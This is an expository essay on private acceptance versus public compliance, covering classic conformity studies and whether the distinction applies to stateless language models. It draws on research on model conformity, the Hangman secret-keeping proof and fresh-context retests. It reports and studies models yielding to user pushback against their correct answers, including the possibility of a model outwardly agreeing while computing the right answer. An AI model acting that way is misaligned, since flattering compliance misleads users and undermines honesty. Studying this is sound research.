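# Private acceptance and stateless language models: what a private answer and a delayed retest can measure

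## How private acceptance is measured in people

Private acceptance is a term from social psychology for a change of view that outlasts the social pressure behind it. Someone who has privately accepted a claim gives it as her own answer even when nobody is pressing her to. The other possible outcome of pressure is public compliance, in which the person says what others want to hear without changing her view. The two look alike at the moment she yields. For example, a student might name Canberra as the capital of Australia, hear from a confident friend that it is Sydney, and then agree that it is Sydney. A chatbot built on a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) can give the same wrong answer after the same exchange, since models also yield to pushback, meaning a message that disputes their answer with or without new evidence. The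 wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the student or the chatbot has changed its mind.

We can test whether the student believes her answer by asking her again where her friend cannot hear, which gives a private response, or a week later when the friend is not around, which gives a delayed retest. She has probably come to believe the answer if she still says Sydney, and was probably just going along if she goes back to Canberra. Psychologists turned this common-sense test into experiments in the 1950s. Inferring what someone believes from a second answer depends on conditions that are easy to overlook because people nearly always meet them.

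### Outcomes of influence and reasons for it

In a 1953 essay on compliant behaviour, Leon Festinger distinguished compliance with private acceptance from compliance without it. Most later writers use "compliance" only for yielding without acceptance. Nail, Di Domenico and MacDonald (2015) point out that several well-known models of the period described a person as moving towards the group, away from it or not at all, but did not distinguish compliance from conversion, their word for conforming with a real change of view. Such models cannot represent what is puzzling about the student.

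In 1955 Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, drew a different distinction, between two reasons for yielding. Normative influence is influence to conform with another's positive expectations, meaning those that lead to good feeling when met and alienation when not. Informational influence is influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". The two usually occur together, but either can occur alone. A person can say things she disbelieves because others believe them, and she can take an opponent's word as evidence without any wish to agree with him. Informational influence can also come from something other than a person. Deutsch and Gerard give the case of someone who judges which of two lines is longer and then learns that a trusted measuring instrument gave the opposite result. The reading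 might well sway her, even though an instrument has no expectations for her to meet.

The motive for yielding and the result of yielding are separate, though textbooks often link them. BCcampus' *Influencing and Conforming*, for example, describes private acceptance as the normal result of informational influence. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but someone can also start repeating an opinion to please her colleagues and end up believing it.

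Herbert Kelman began by contrasting public conformity with private acceptance, but grew dissatisfied with that distinction. As Kelman (1961) explains in *Processes of Opinion Change*, he was troubled by accounts of ideological converts and of prisoners who had gone through "thought reform" in Communist China. These people were not pretending to hold their new beliefs, but the beliefs were isolated from the rest of their values and depended heavily on outside support, so "private acceptance" did not fit them either. Kelman therefore described three processes. In compliance, a person yields to get a favourable reaction, and expresses the new opinion only when the influencing party can observe it or is likely to find out. In identification, she yields because the opinion belongs to a relationship or role through which she defines herself. She believes it in private as well as in public, but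 expresses it only when that role is active. In internalisation, she adopts the opinion because its content fits her own values, and she can express it whenever the issue touches those values, regardless of who is present.

This gives a prediction for each process about what the person will say as the conditions change.

| Process | Source can see the answer | Answer is private, source still in mind | Answer is private, source out of mind |
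|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | new opinion | old opinion | old opinion |
| Identification | new opinion | new opinion | old opinion |
| Internalisation | new opinion | new opinion | new opinion |

Identification, in the middle row, is hard to classify with a simple test. It would look like acceptance if a private question came right after the exchange, and like compliance if the question came in another setting. Kelman adds that the three processes seldom occur in pure form and that competing values can outweigh even an internalised opinion on a given occasion, so the table describes tendencies.

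### Public and private answers in the laboratory

The best-known measurements of yielding come from *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956). Asch placed one unsuspecting student in a group with usually seven to nine others who were secretly following his instructions. Everyone called out in turn which of three lines matched a standard, and the student answered next to last. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the majority unanimously named a line that was wrong by at least three quarters of an inch. Across 123 students, 36.8 per cent of the answers in those rounds were errors in the majority's direction. The error rate was 0.7 per cent among 37 students who judged the lines without hearing anybody else. The 123 students varied widely, with 29 never yielding and six yielding every time.

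The 36.8 per cent figure does not distinguish students who had begun to doubt their eyes from students who did not want to stand out. Asch then had 14 more students arrive "late". The experimenter told each of them that he could not be included in the spoken round but could sit down and write his answers. They heard the same majority give the same wrong answers, and their error rate was 12.5 per cent. If these rates are taken at face value, roughly 24 of the 37 percentage points depended on having to answer aloud, and the written error rate was still about 12 points above the control rate. But 14 people is a small sample, and Asch regarded only the difference from the control group as statistically conclusive, not the difference from the main experiment.

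Deutsch and Gerard went further in removing the audience. In their face-to-face condition, three confederates sat with the subject, much as in Asch's experiment. In the anonymous condition, partitions separated the subjects, who pressed buttons and watched lights that supposedly showed the others' choices but were controlled by an accomplice. Each subject did one series with the lines in view and one from memory, for a total of 24 misleading rounds. Subjects averaged 7.08 errors in the majority's direction face to face and 5.92 behind the partitions, with 13 people in each condition.

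The partitions removed about one error in six, whereas letting subjects write their answers privately had removed about two in three in Asch's experiment. The two set-ups differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but questionnaires afterwards showed one reason for the small drop: many subjects had not grasped that the others could not tell whose answer was whose. Deutsch and Gerard thought that a clearer guarantee of anonymity would have reduced errors further. Even with normative pressure largely gone, their subjects erred more than people who judge alone, and they took this as a sign that the subjects were treating the others' answers as evidence. If that is right, politeness does not explain a fair part of the conformity Asch measured.

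Another condition in the same study suggests that people can feel group pressure even when they answer anonymously. Fifteen subjects sat behind the same partitions, but this time the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the members of the five most accurate groups out of twenty. Errors more than doubled, to an average of 12.47, even though the prize was for accuracy. Seven of the fifteen wrote, without prompting, that they had felt an obligation to the other members of their group.

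Kelman's doctoral research, described in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006), shows that a group that agrees more outwardly can change less inwardly. Seventh-grade pupils heard a message about comic books that went against their own attitudes, then wrote essays giving their views. The experimenter pushed some of them hard to support the message, with instructions and an assured reward, and left others much freer. The pupils under strong pressure wrote more conforming essays. But questionnaires before and after showed that attitudes had changed more in the freer group, even among pupils whose essays had disagreed with the message.

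*Compliance, identification, and internalization* (Kelman, 1958) reports a direct test of the three-process scheme. Black first-year college students heard one of four taped interviews on an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 school segregation decision. The speaker came across as powerful (able to reward and punish), attractive or credible in three versions, and as none of these in the control version. Every student then filled in three attitude questionnaires: one that the speaker would see, one that he would not see but that they answered with him still on their minds, and a later one with neither surveillance nor any reminder of him. The results matched the table above. The powerful speaker's influence depended on surveillance, the attractive speaker's on students having him in mind, and the credible speaker's on neither.

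By the third questionnaire, the speaker had dropped out of view, but time had also passed, so students who had agreed with the attractive speaker might simply have forgotten what he said. Students who heard the credible speaker kept their changed views over the same interval, so forgetting alone is not a good explanation of the pattern.

Kelman's design also has the same people answer in public and in private, which matters for the question about the student and her friend. Asch, like Deutsch and Gerard, took public and private answers from different people. That comparison measures how much yielding a public setting adds on average, but it cannot show whether this particular student believes what she said. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, object that most measures of conformity still do not separate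 compliance from acceptance, and they built a task that detects both in the same individual. They found both, and compliance increased with the size of the majority.

Personality scores give some indirect support to the idea that answering in private removes one kind of pressure. In *Increased Conformity to Social Hierarchy Under Public Eyes* (2021), people who scored higher on fear of negative evaluation shifted their preferences more towards those of higher-ranking partners in public (a correlation of 0.34). In private the correlation was 0.1, too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between two modest correlations is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if worry about looking bad drove part of the public shift and little of the private one.

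### Asking again later

The delayed retest is older than the private questionnaire. In the 1930s Muzafer Sherif asked groups to judge how far a light moved, though the movement was an illusion. According to the encyclopedia article *Social Influence*, group members gradually converged on one figure and kept giving it when they were later alone. Acceptance was easier here than with Asch's lines because nobody had a clear perception of their own to return to, so the group's figure was about the best evidence available.

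Memory is a harder case, because the person once had an answer. In 2011, Micah Edelson and colleagues retested people once a group's influence was gone, to separate the memory errors that lasted from those that passed. *Social Conformity in Autism* (2018) reports a similar retest, in which some of the influence had come from other people and some from a computer algorithm. After the social influence was removed, participants without autism kept to a wrong answer on 27.0 per cent of the trials where the experimenters had applied that influence, and autistic participants did so on 28.1 per cent. The paper classes these persistent errors as private conformity.

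The figures for the algorithm were 19.2 and 22.5 per cent, so wrong answers persisted nearly as often as they did after social influence. Hardly anyone seeks an algorithm's approval, which makes it similar to Deutsch and Gerard's measuring instrument. Much of the lasting change therefore looks informational. Some of it may not be, because among the participants without autism, persistent errors were reliably more common after social influence than after the algorithm's.

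Yi Huang, Keith Kendrick and Rongjun Yu concluded in 2014 that conformity to other people's opinions lasts no more than three days, but *The neuroscience of social conformity* (2015) describes a study in which the brain's response to a disagreement predicted changes in preference several months later. Both could be right, since an average shift can disappear while some individuals keep theirs. If the student returns to her old answer after a week, she may never have believed the answer was Sydney, or she may have believed it at first and then stopped. A delayed retest alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, so it helps to also have a private answer from soon after the exchange.

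Acceptance can also increase with delay. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that people at first discounted material from sources they considered untrustworthy. Over time they tended to separate the content from its source, and then they accepted it. Someone who had resisted at first would therefore appear persuaded on a late enough retest. That persuasion is genuine, but it could not be detected in the answer given at the time of the pressure.

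### Where the human test leaks

A private answer in an experiment is hidden from the group but not from the experimenter. In Asch's experiment, all but one of the students who wrote their answers assumed that he would compare those answers with the majority's. They said that this had made no difference to them, but Asch gave their assurance little weight because subjects in his studies routinely underestimated how much circumstances affected their independence. He concluded that the written judgments were not fully private.

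A promise of privacy works only to the extent that the subject believes it. Deutsch and Gerard ran into this problem in some anonymous sessions where they had people write down their own judgment before seeing the others' answers, to learn whether a prior commitment would protect it. Average errors fell from 5.92 to 1.38 when subjects signed the sheet and knew they would hand it in, and to 1.37 when the sheet was unsigned and they had been told that nobody would collect it. When people wrote on a Magic Pad, a toy slate that wipes clean when its plastic cover is lifted, the average was 3.90. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that ink on paper felt public whatever the instructions said, and that only the slate felt private.

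The experimenter can also be a source of pressure. In *How conformity can lead to polarised social behaviour* (2021), participants' attitudes became more generous or more selfish after they learned about the choices of an extreme group, an extreme individual or a computer. With the computer, the shift came mainly from participants who were more prone to conform to the demands of authority. The paper attributes this to their meeting the experimenter's expectations rather than following the computer. In such a case, a retest with the computer switched off would not remove the pressure, because the experimenter would still be present.

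Giving a public answer can also change the private opinion of the person who gives it. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) examines what happens to a private opinion when someone has to speak against it, starting from two earlier studies by Janis and King. In those studies, when people had to improvise a speech for a position they disagreed with, their private opinion moved towards the speech, at least under some conditions. A student who says "Sydney" only to end an argument with a friend may therefore come to favour Sydney a little because of her own words. A retest would record acceptance, but it would be wrong to conclude that the friend's reasons had persuaded her.

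People also like to stay consistent with how they have already responded. Asch ran a version of his experiment with only two lines to choose between, in which subjects tended either to yield nearly always or to hold out. When he brought back the third line without a pause, they carried on as before, although subjects in his main experiment had been spread much more evenly between these extremes under the same conditions. He attributed this to a commitment they felt to their earlier stand. In Deutsch and Gerard's study, subjects who began with the harder series, answering from memory, averaged 5.71 errors over both series, against 4.12 for those who began with the lines in view. Giving in once seems to have made it easier to give in again. A repeated answer on a retest can therefore come from the person's view of the question or from her memory of what she said last time, and asking twice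 does not by itself show which.

### What the test takes for granted

Better procedures can reduce these practical problems, for example by guaranteeing privacy more convincingly, using a second experimenter, or wording the question differently. But the measurements also rest on four assumptions that no improvement in procedure can make true.

1. One subject is present on both occasions. The student who answers next week is the one whom the friend contradicted. If somebody else answered, the second reply would say something about the group they both come from and nothing about whether she had changed her mind.

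2. The subject has a view that she can hold and hide. Compliance in the psychologists' sense requires a belief that stays put while the words change. Asch's control group makes this plausible for his students, since people who see those lines and hear no one else almost never get them wrong.

3. If the influence took hold, it left a trace in the subject that survives its source. A belief that the friend's remark has changed goes home with the student, even if she forgets the remark. Without some such carrier, a return to the old answer would be certain in advance, and it could not count as a sign that she had only been complying.

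4. The retest is free of the pressure. The friend is gone, the student knows it, and nothing else in the new situation pushes towards the same answer, whether that is an experimenter with evident hopes or a reminder of what she said before.

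## What a language model carries from one answer to the next

A student who has come to believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia keeps that belief after she leaves, and a retest a week later can detect it. When a chatbot has just answered "Sydney" under pushback, there are only a few places where anything from the exchange could remain. Those places depend on how a model produces a reply.

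### One token at a time

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same in every conversation until someone trains the model again. The model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. All the text it receives at a given moment is its context. A chatbot's context includes the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the chatbot's own earlier replies.

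One run of the function, called a forward pass, turns the context into a probability for each possible next token. If the context ends with a question about the capital of Australia, "Canberra" might get 95 per cent and "Sydney" 4 per cent, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens (the figures are invented). The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds that token to the end of the context and runs the function again. It repeats these steps until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply.

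Strictly speaking, the forward pass gives each token i a raw score zᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

τ is the temperature. At a low temperature, the model draws the most likely token nearly every time, and at a higher one it draws other tokens more often. Because the draw is random, a chatbot can give two different answers to the same question even though nothing has happened in between.

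The whole process fits in one line:

y ~ p(y | x, c; θ)

Here x is the question, c is the rest of the context, θ stands for the weights and y is the reply. The sign ~ means that y is a random draw from the probabilities on its right. Since the model builds the reply token by token, the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one calculated with the earlier ones already in place:

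p(y | x, c; θ) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Apart from random sampling, the answer depends only on the question x, the context c and the weights θ. Suppose a user insists that the answer is Sydney. His message changes the context from c to a longer text c′ but leaves θ unchanged. The model then draws its next answer from p(y | x, c′; θ), which may well favour Sydney.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless" in its guide for developers. A chat feels continuous because the program sends the earlier conversation with every new message. OpenAI can also store the conversation on its servers, so developers only have to send a reference to it. But the model still processes the stored text as input each time, and OpenAI bills for it as input.

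To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every new token, the software saves the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computed for the earlier text. These can look like a hidden memory, and they can hold a good deal that the words don't spell out, such as whether a message sounds annoyed. But they add no memory beyond the text, because the same text and the same weights give the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. If someone wiped the saved activations in the middle of a conversation, the software could recompute them, and only time would be lost. If someone edits an early message, the saved activations from that point on no longer apply. Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude models, describes one such case, in which dropping a piece of earlier reasoning from the context changes the saved material from that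 position onward.

### The places where something can stay

That leaves four carriers.

| Carrier | What it holds | Can the user see it? | Does it reach a new conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | what the user and the chatbot have written | yes | no |
| Hidden reasoning, if the provider keeps it | text the model wrote before its replies | no, or only a summary | no |
| Stored notes | whatever a program saved from earlier exchanges | depends on the product | yes, if the program inserts them |
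| Weights | the effects of training | no | yes, every one |

The transcript, the hidden reasoning and the notes are all text in c, and only training changes θ. Some chatbot products now save notes about their users, but without such a feature a new conversation normally starts with none.

Providers have recently changed what they do with hidden reasoning, which many current models write out before they reply. For some time, providers usually discarded this text once the reply was finished. The GPT-5.5 version of OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that the user's messages and the model's replies carry over from one step of a conversation to the next, but the reasoning does not. If the model calls outside tools during a task, though, OpenAI advises developers to send the reasoning back so that the model can continue from it. For the downloadable gpt-oss models, OpenAI's *How to handle the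 raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* also tells developers to drop earlier reasoning after a final answer.

Newer models can keep their reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI has a setting that puts the available reasoning from all earlier turns back into the context. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, this setting works on GPT-5.6 and later. Anthropic keeps reasoning from all earlier turns by default on Opus models from Claude Opus 4.5 onward, Sonnet models from Sonnet 4.6 onward, Haiku 5.5, and its Fable and Mythos models. On older Anthropic models, such as Sonnet 4.5, the reasoning lasts only for the current turn.

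Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how this works. The developer's program receives the reasoning in encrypted form and sends it back with each new request, along with the rest of the conversation, so even here nothing stays inside the model between requests. The reasoning can also be lost, for instance if the developer switches to a model that cannot read it. Whether a chatbot carries unspoken reasoning from one reply to the next therefore depends on its version and on the developer's settings. Researchers who run experiments on private views have to report both.

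### Why a public transcript cannot hold a secret

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) used a short proof about the children's game to show what follows if the transcript is all a language model carries from one answer to the next. In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and shows a blank for each letter. The other player guesses letters, and the host fills in the correct ones.

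The proof concerns an agent whose replies depend only on the public conversation. If Hₜ₋₁ is everything both sides have written so far and xₜ is the newest message, the agent's reply is

yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where π stands for the agent's probabilities over possible replies. In terms of the earlier formula, c contains the public transcript and nothing else. A good host has to meet two requirements. All her replies must be correct for one fixed secret word, which Baldelli and colleagues call hidden-state consistency. And until the rules of the game settle the matter, at least one other word must still fit the transcript, or the secret is out. They call this public underdetermination.

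Suppose the player has guessed the letter p and the board shows a p followed by five blanks. "Planet" and "puzzle" both fit. The player now guesses z. A host who chose "planet" must reply that there is no z, and a host who chose "puzzle" must write z in the third and fourth places. But the transcript so far is the same in both cases, so the agent's probabilities for its next reply are the same too. If it denies the z with probability q, it will be right with probability q if the word was "planet" and at most 1 − q if the word was "puzzle", so it cannot be certain to answer correctly in both cases.

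Answering at random does not help, because a coin toss at this stage has no connection with a word chosen three turns ago. The agent could answer correctly in both cases if the two transcripts differed, but then the difference would reveal the word. An agent with only the public transcript therefore cannot guarantee both that the word stays secret and that its answers are consistent with that word.

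### Asking one agent in several copies of the conversation

An ordinary game seldom reveals that the host has no secret word, because each reply only has to fit the earlier ones. Baldelli and colleagues therefore copied the conversation after four turns and continued each copy differently. In one copy, they asked the agent to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether a particular candidate was the word, yes or no. The five candidates included the revealed word, and each was meant to fit the board. An agent passed if it said yes to the word it had revealed and no to the others, without having given the word away earlier. Researchers cannot run this test on a person, because she would remember the first question when answering the second.

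They ran the same test on a more practical task, in which the agent plays a patient with an undisclosed illness and a medical trainee asks about symptoms. They tested four open-weight models, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and ran 50 conversations for every combination of model, task and set-up. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the agent passed.

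| Task and set-up | gpt-oss 20B | gpt-oss 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, transcript only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman, all hidden reasoning kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Hangman, private notes | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, transcript only | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Diagnosis, all hidden reasoning kept | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Diagnosis, private notes | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

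The "private notes" rows come from the set-up that did best overall. After each reply, a separate call to the model rewrote a short block of notes that the player never saw, and the next request included those notes. They typically took up fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth as many as the full reasoning. When the model had to decide whether to update its notes, it usually did worse. Qwen3 32B passed in 12 per cent of Hangman games that way, compared with 92 per cent with the automatic update.

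Baldelli and colleagues also tried four existing memory systems, which save facts from the conversation and retrieve them later. Agents using these systems passed in at most 14 per cent of Hangman games, because the secret word had never appeared in the conversation and there was nothing useful to save. Results on the diagnosis task were more mixed. One system raised gpt-oss 120B's score from 26 to 50 per cent but helped the other models little or not at all.

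Private notes barely helped Qwen3 32B on the diagnosis task. Given only the transcript, it often named the illness in public, which counts as a failure regardless of what it has retained. The gpt-oss models failed differently in Hangman. The 120B model often answered yes to several different words, while the smaller one tended to answer no to every candidate, including the one it had just revealed in another copy of the same conversation.

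Commercial chatbots did no better. In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues started a game with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and all three answered a guess as if they had a word. When asked directly afterwards, all three said that no word was written anywhere in the conversation. Gemini's displayed reasoning summary shows that it chose "galaxy" in the first turn. When the player guessed the letter A, it switched to "jungle" and replied that there was no A.

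The Claude model in that demonstration was Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic strips out its earlier reasoning. The theorem does not apply to a newer model that keeps its reasoning. Like the agents in the "all hidden reasoning kept" rows, such a model can hold a secret in text that the player never sees.

### Stored answers and recomputed answers

The proof assumes a host that might have picked either word. A model whose weights produce "planet" in every game it hosts would meet both requirements, as Baldelli and colleagues define them, with nothing except the public transcript. Each of its replies would be correct for "planet", and because it never writes the word down, the player could not rule out "puzzle" before the guess of z. But the model could not stick to "puzzle" in a game where chance had made it start with "puzzle". The theorem therefore rules out keeping an arbitrary choice, but not repeating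 an answer that the weights produce whenever the question comes up.

Real models do favour certain words in this way. When Baldelli and colleagues asked for the secret word, gpt-oss 120B most often said "planet" and the smaller gpt-oss "python", while the two Qwen models tended towards "elephant" and "apple". Yet gpt-oss 120B failed 88 per cent of its Hangman games when it had only the transcript. A model that usually says "planet" when asked to name a word may still say "yes" when asked whether the word is "puzzle", because it computes the answer to each question separately. Recomputing therefore gives a stable answer only where the weights strongly favour that answer, and a stable answer to one wording does not guarantee a compatible answer to another.

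Well-known facts are the clearest case of an answer that is stable without being remembered. A model that gives "Canberra" as Australia's capital on Monday and again on Friday computes the answer twice from the same weights, without storing Monday's answer. A pocket calculator likewise gives 56 for 7 × 8 every time without any record of earlier calculations.

A person can be persuaded without showing it, so two people who give the same answer may leave a conversation with different beliefs. For example, two students hear a friend insist that Australia's capital is Sydney, and both reply that it is Canberra. One is unmoved, but the other has privately begun to think the friend is right, and next week she will say Sydney.

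If two copies of a chatbot have the same weights and the same conversation, keep no hidden reasoning, and both write "Canberra", they have identical probabilities for every later reply. One copy therefore can't be persuaded while the other is not. The friend's message may have made "Sydney" more likely on the next turn, but the effect is the same for both copies and lasts only as long as the message stays in the context. Neither copy has anywhere to store a secret change of view beyond what the text and the weights already determine. This is the same argument as the Hangman proof, with "persuaded or not" in place of the secret word.

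A model might still merely go along with a user. It might compute on every forward pass that the capital is Canberra and that the user wants to hear Sydney, and then write "Sydney". This would need no memory, because the model could work out both things each time. The argument excludes only a difference between two copies that nothing in their contexts explains. If the provider keeps hidden reasoning, two copies can differ, because one may have written that the friend has a point and the other that he is wrong.

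### What happens when the first answer is removed

If a model's first answer survives only as text, a researcher can delete that text and measure how it affected the next answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked a model which of two figures was the latitude of a given city. A second prompt then gave the model advice from another language model and asked for a final answer. The researchers had invented this adviser. It agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or gave no recommendation, and its stated accuracy ranged from 50 to 100 per cent.

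The most important manipulation here was whether the model's first answer stayed in the transcript. Half the conditions kept it, and the other half replaced it with "xx". A final answer counted as a "change of mind" if it differed from the first, even if the first had been replaced.

Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. It changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent of the time when that answer was shown. Most of the gap came from cases where the adviser disagreed, which are the closest to pushback. In those cases, Gemma changed its answer 85.0 per cent of the time with its first answer hidden and 39.2 per cent of the time with it shown.

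When its earlier answer is hidden, the model has to answer the question again from scratch, so some switching is due to chance. The conditions without a recommendation give an idea of how much. In those conditions, Gemma never changed an answer it was shown, while the reported averages imply that it changed about 12 per cent of hidden ones. Those switches were more common when the model had been less confident at first. (The researchers measured confidence as the probability that the forward pass gave to the chosen option, rescaled to match the model's actual accuracy.) This is to be expected if the answer is recomputed, because an option that the weights give 95 per cent will nearly always be chosen again, while one they give 60 per cent often won't be.

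Other models showed the same bias to different degrees. OpenAI's o1-preview, tested on fewer questions, changed its answer 42.6 per cent of the time with the first answer hidden and 18.1 per cent with it shown. GPT-4o is a partial exception. Without a recommendation, it changed its answer in 35.2 per cent of hidden cases and 0.7 per cent of shown ones, but when the adviser disagreed, it did so about equally often in both, at 87.9 and 83.8 per cent. In work on silent dissent in groups of model agents, agents also yielded more when their earlier answers were missing from their context.

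Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the models were simply copying the answer in the transcript. They gave Gemma a task it always gets right, saying which of two numbers is even, and replaced its real answer with a false one. Gemma moved away from the false answer in 74.5 per cent of cases, compared with 8.8 per cent when the transcript showed its real, correct answer, so it was not simply copying. But it kept the false answer in about a quarter of cases, so a false record of what the model said can sometimes lead it to repeat that answer, as a true record can.

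Another control tested whether text in the context simply outweighs knowledge in the weights. The researchers invented the cities and listed all 400 latitudes in the prompt, so both the facts and the first answer were in the context. The gap hardly changed. When the first answer was hidden, 33.2 per cent switched, compared with 17.2 per cent when it was shown.

The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible first answer to a different language model. In that condition, the model changed its answer 31.3 per cent of the time when the first answer was hidden and 33.2 per cent when it was shown. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence of a drive towards self-consistency, like the one in people. The parallel is fair, since Deutsch and Gerard's subjects also yielded much less once they had written down their own judgment. But a more modest reading is that models learn from text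 in which speakers usually stand by what they have just said, so labelling an answer as the speaker's own makes the model more likely to repeat it. The experiment does not decide between the two. On either reading, the first answer influences the model largely because it is visible and labelled as the model's own.

The same experiment also measured how far disagreement ought to have moved the model. Suppose it starts out 80 per cent confident in option b, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time picks a. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in b should fall to

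(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63,

so b is still the better bet. With its first answer hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence after disagreement by about 2.6 times the amount that Bayes' rule allows, whereas it gave agreement roughly its proper weight. It even overreacted to worthless advice. An adviser with 50 per cent accuracy on a two-way question is no better than a coin, as the prompt itself pointed out, and yet Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77 per cent. A good deal of this yielding therefore cannot be a response to evidence.

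Repeating the experiment on a current model takes more care. If a provider keeps hidden reasoning, replacing the visible answer with "xx" may leave the same answer in the preceding reasoning, so the researcher has to remove both.

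## Asking the question again in a fresh conversation

The simplest way to get a chatbot away from a user who is pressing it is to ask the question again in a new conversation, with none of the earlier exchange in the context. This is called a fresh-context query. Researchers use it in place of a private response, and we learn something useful from it, though not what we would learn from a person's private answer. It is uninformative as a delayed retest, though it is tempting to use it as one.

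### What the model says alone

Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of Australia 100 times, each time in a new conversation. The share of each answer estimates

p(y | x, ∅; θ),

which is the earlier formula with an empty context, ∅, in place of c. If the model says "Canberra" in 90 of the 100 trials, its true probability of saying so is probably between 84 and 96 per cent. (The standard error of a share p over N trials is √(p(1 − p)/N), which is 3 points here.)

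Repeated trials also reveal changes that a single answer hides. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, used the model's most likely initial answer to each question as the baseline. That answer would still be "Canberra" if its probability dropped from 95 to 55 per cent.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) describes an earlier study that compared a model's initial "private" answer with a second one, given after the model had seen other responses. But the students who wrote their answers down in Asch's experiment had already heard the majority. A model in a fresh conversation hasn't heard any other answers, so its answers correspond to those of Asch's control group. Comparing them with answers given under pressure shows how much the model yields, but not how much of that is compliance and how much is acceptance, because either would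 produce the same gap.

Two studies of group discussions between model agents show that what a private answer measures depends heavily on where the researcher asks for it. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) put 20 agents in each discussion and told 16 of them in their instructions that they opposed a policy. Before the discussion, each agent gave its private opinion in a separate context with no group history. Depending on the model, 64 to 94 per cent of the 16 opponents then raised no objection in public. The title's conclusion that "no one believes" rests on private answers that repeated an assigned opinion and came before the discussion could have changed it.

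Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds while up to three of them kept asserting a false answer. After every round they asked each of the other agents for its own answer in a separate call, hidden from the group. They included the last five rounds of discussion in that call because, they write, "an agent's state is its context". Only 0.2 per cent gave the false answer before the discussion. With three agents asserting it, 60.5 per cent gave it at the end. If Huang and colleagues had asked the final question in a fresh conversation, they would have got about 0.2 per cent again and could have concluded that the agents had known the right answer but not said it.

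### An Asch experiment on frontier models

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) made the most careful use of fresh conversations so far in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, an October 2026 experiment on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They replaced Asch's lines with ten sentences that each had a word missing, because language models learn to predict words. In one sentence, a boy feels a deep sense of ____ at his new school despite a warm welcome.

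Each model first filled in each blank freely, 100 times. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou counted a word as already favoured by the model if it appeared in at least five of those trials. They then had another model supply words that had not appeared, at three distances in meaning from the most frequent one. For "dread", the near word was often "anxiety" and the far word "excitement".

The test was a multiple-choice question with two of these words and two fillers. Each model answered it 100 times alone, then 100 times with each of four group sizes. In the group trials, the prompt listed 1, 2, 5 or 10 other "participants" who had all picked whichever of the two words the model chose less often alone. Every trial was a new conversation with a single message. The measure is the rise in the less-chosen word's share of the answers. The table shows each model's average rise, in percentage points, with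 ten participants, for questions that paired the model's most frequent word with another word.

| Model | Word it already favoured | Near word it never gave | Medium word it never gave | Far word it never gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 68 | 27 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 35 | 27 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 | 33 | 24 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33 | 13 | 19 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 63 | 53 | 0 |
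| Gemini 4 Argon | 43 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

Across all six models, the rise was 49 points for favoured words, 30 for near ones, 24 for medium ones and 0 for far ones. A single participant moved favoured words by 22 points, and going from five participants to ten made little difference. The first column is based on few questions, from eight for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash down to two for Gemini 4 Argon. One of Argon's questions showed no shift and the other showed a shift of 85 points.

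Some odd cases also don't show up in the averages. GPT-6 Sol never chose "anxiety" over "dread" when alone. It did so 96 per cent of the time with five participants, but only 68 per cent with ten. Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved away from the group on one question. When alone, it described an almost empty gallery as "deserted" in 43 per cent of trials, but it did so in only 2 per cent when ten participants had picked that word.

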